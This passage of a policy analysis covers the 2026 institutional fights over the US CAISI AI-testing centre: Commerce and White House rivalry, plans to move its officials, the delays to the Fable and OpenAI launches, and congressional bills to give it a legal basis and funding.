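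In Transformer's judgment, CAISI was peripheral to this decision too. But Axios, quoted in Longer Ramblings' *Fables*, reported that Lutnick wanted to be sure that "all relevant parts of the government have tested and approved the model". CAISI was very likely one of those parts, because it belongs to Lutnick's department and has had a testing agreement with OpenAI since 2024. None of these accounts mentions any CAISI findings, so its approval could have been decisive or just one of several.

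The OpenAI case is harder to assess than Anthropic's because OpenAI agreed to a delay when asked, which left outsiders much less to examine. Anthropic's resistance led to official letters, a public defence from the company and questions in Congress.

Both companies expected more government testing afterwards. Anthropic promised to give "designated government partners" early access to its strongest models and their safeguards, and to send its own engineers to help with testing. It didn't say which agencies would take part. Transformer reported that CAISI was expected to have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards the White House was preparing. In an October report carried by CNA, Reuters said CAISI had a role in the finished framework.

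That is some evidence that the administration had not pushed the centre aside. But under the June order, the NSA's director decides which models the framework covers. The centre could run many of the tests while another agency decides what the results mean.

### Commerce and the National Cyber Director

Cairncross heads the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy. In June, unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that he and his allies wanted more say over how the government evaluates AI models. The Journal's article, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, describes two moves against CAISI besides the halt on its reports. White House officials told CAISI to remove its May announcement of agreements with three developers. The White House also published a national-security memo whose section on AI threats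 mentioned security officials but not CAISI.

Both sides had a reasonable case. Commerce already had the testers, and it had agreements and working relationships with the companies. But its main job is to promote American business, which can conflict with telling a company that its product is dangerous. Cairncross could argue that a model able to break into networks should be handled by people who defend networks.

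OpenAI sided with CAISI, discussing the centre's importance with officials and publishing a proposal to give it more money and responsibility. This support is partly a tribute to the centre's staff, but it isn't neutral evidence, because a company may well prefer a tester it knows to security officials who might delay its launches. David Sacks, the investor who had been Trump's AI adviser, worried that overzealous testing would slow the industry whoever ran it.

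The alliances were less clear-cut than the Journal's article suggests. Cairncross and Bessent, the reported winners from the June order, were quarrelling by the middle of the month, according to anonymous sources in Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, and Bessent's allies thought Cairncross was acting without enough urgency. A White House spokesperson said the two were working closely together.

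Lutnick seems to have been willing to involve others in running the centre. A senior Commerce official told The Information that, about six months before October, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to help run it. That would have been around the time the White House removed Burns. The official had an interest in making Lutnick look cooperative, and it is unclear how Cairncross and Kratsios responded.

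The centre is also not among the agencies named for Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that the June order called for. This is weaker evidence of a snub than the national-security memo, because the clearinghouse deals with flaws in ordinary software rather than tests of AI models. The omission could still cause delays, because when a model finds a new flaw during one of the centre's tests, the testers will have to pass it to another agency before anyone can distribute a patch.

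### Moving towards the White House

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to Reuters' summary on CNA, its source was an unnamed White House official, who said coordination problems with Commerce had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions.

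Four weeks later, an Associated Press article carried by ABC News described a looser arrangement. Two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said the administration had recently asked officials at the centre to report informally to a White House office.

These may be two descriptions of the same arrangement, or the administration may have replaced the planned transfer with an informal one. The difference matters because after a formal transfer, Congress would know whom to question about a missing report. That would be less clear under an informal arrangement in which Raman is officially in charge but instructions come from elsewhere.

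The events of June are the best argument for the move. Politico's list of the officials who dealt with Anthropic before the ultimatum includes no one from CAISI. An evaluator in those discussions could have told the officials whether weaker models did the same things as the jailbroken Fable. Amodei argued that they did and failed to persuade the officials, but he had a product to protect, and they might have listened to their own expert.

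Supporters also told the Associated Press that being nearer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Kratsios told a House committee in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" because it has to compete with private employers for testers. But Congress sets the budget, so the White House can only request more money.

Critics fear that the White House will alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do the evaluations. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center objects more broadly that treating model safety as a national-security matter encourages secrecy and draws attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The Associated Press gives no example of an altered finding, though outsiders would struggle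 to detect a muted one.

The Commerce Department had not protected the centre's independence very well, although the objection assumes that it had. While CAISI was still inside Commerce, the White House removed its director, made it take down a web page and stopped its reports. Remler's account of the DeepSeek-R1 results suggests that Commerce's leaders could delay a finding too. The new arrangement may therefore change less than critics fear, although it makes interference easier because an official who wants softer wording no longer has to go through another department.

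The American centre is also small, with less than a third of UK AISI's staff, and it had no permanent director when the reports came out. If three of its most senior people spend their days at the White House, fewer experienced people are left to design tests and catch mistakes.

The centre may also have moved closer to officials who won't make the major decisions. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists its leaders as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. They report directly to Trump and Wiles. The list does not include Kratsios, Cairncross or anyone from Commerce. If Trump uses Clayton's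 group to settle disputes about AI, the centre's staff will still need someone to take their findings to it.

By November Trump had formally established the force and asked his outside council of science and technology advisers, which includes Sacks, for a report on AI's risks. The centre's staff seem well placed to contribute to both, but the White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI.

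### Putting the centre into law

Congress could make the centre harder to close by giving it a permanent legal basis. In June 2026, the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to do this, H.R. 9363, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It appears to be the bill that Transformer calls the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would also order a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST and give it more authority.

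The bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice what the centre gets from Congress now. Obernolte thinks it will eventually need closer to $100 million. Accounts differ on why the bill doesn't include that figure. FedScoop reports that he proposed an amendment for that amount, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need. Two sources told Transformer that a House spending rule had blocked such amendments before anyone formally introduced them. The bill would only permit the spending, and Congress would have to provide the money in a separate spending bill.

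A broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, would authorise the full $100 million. Obernolte drafted it with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. One section would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in Commerce, and would have it license the private auditors who check AI models. Leading developers would need a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The draft would also override some state AI laws, and Transformer reports that Democrats' objections to this left the bill almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. That Congress ends in January 2027, when any bill that hasn't become law lapses.

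Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to another department, according to Transformer's sources. The Energy Department has supercomputers and national-security expertise, while the State Department knows more about diplomacy and the Pentagon knows more about military uses. Moving to any of them would free the centre from Commerce's duty to promote business. But companies might be less willing to share unreleased models with the Pentagon, especially after its dispute with Anthropic.

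A permanent legal basis would have protected CAISI from closure, but closure wasn't its main problem in 2026. Officials could still have decided on Fable without waiting for CAISI's tests, and told the centre to stop publishing. To prevent that, a law would need to specify when the centre must publish and who must respond to its findings. Legal status doesn't guarantee funding either, since Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment even though it was established by law.
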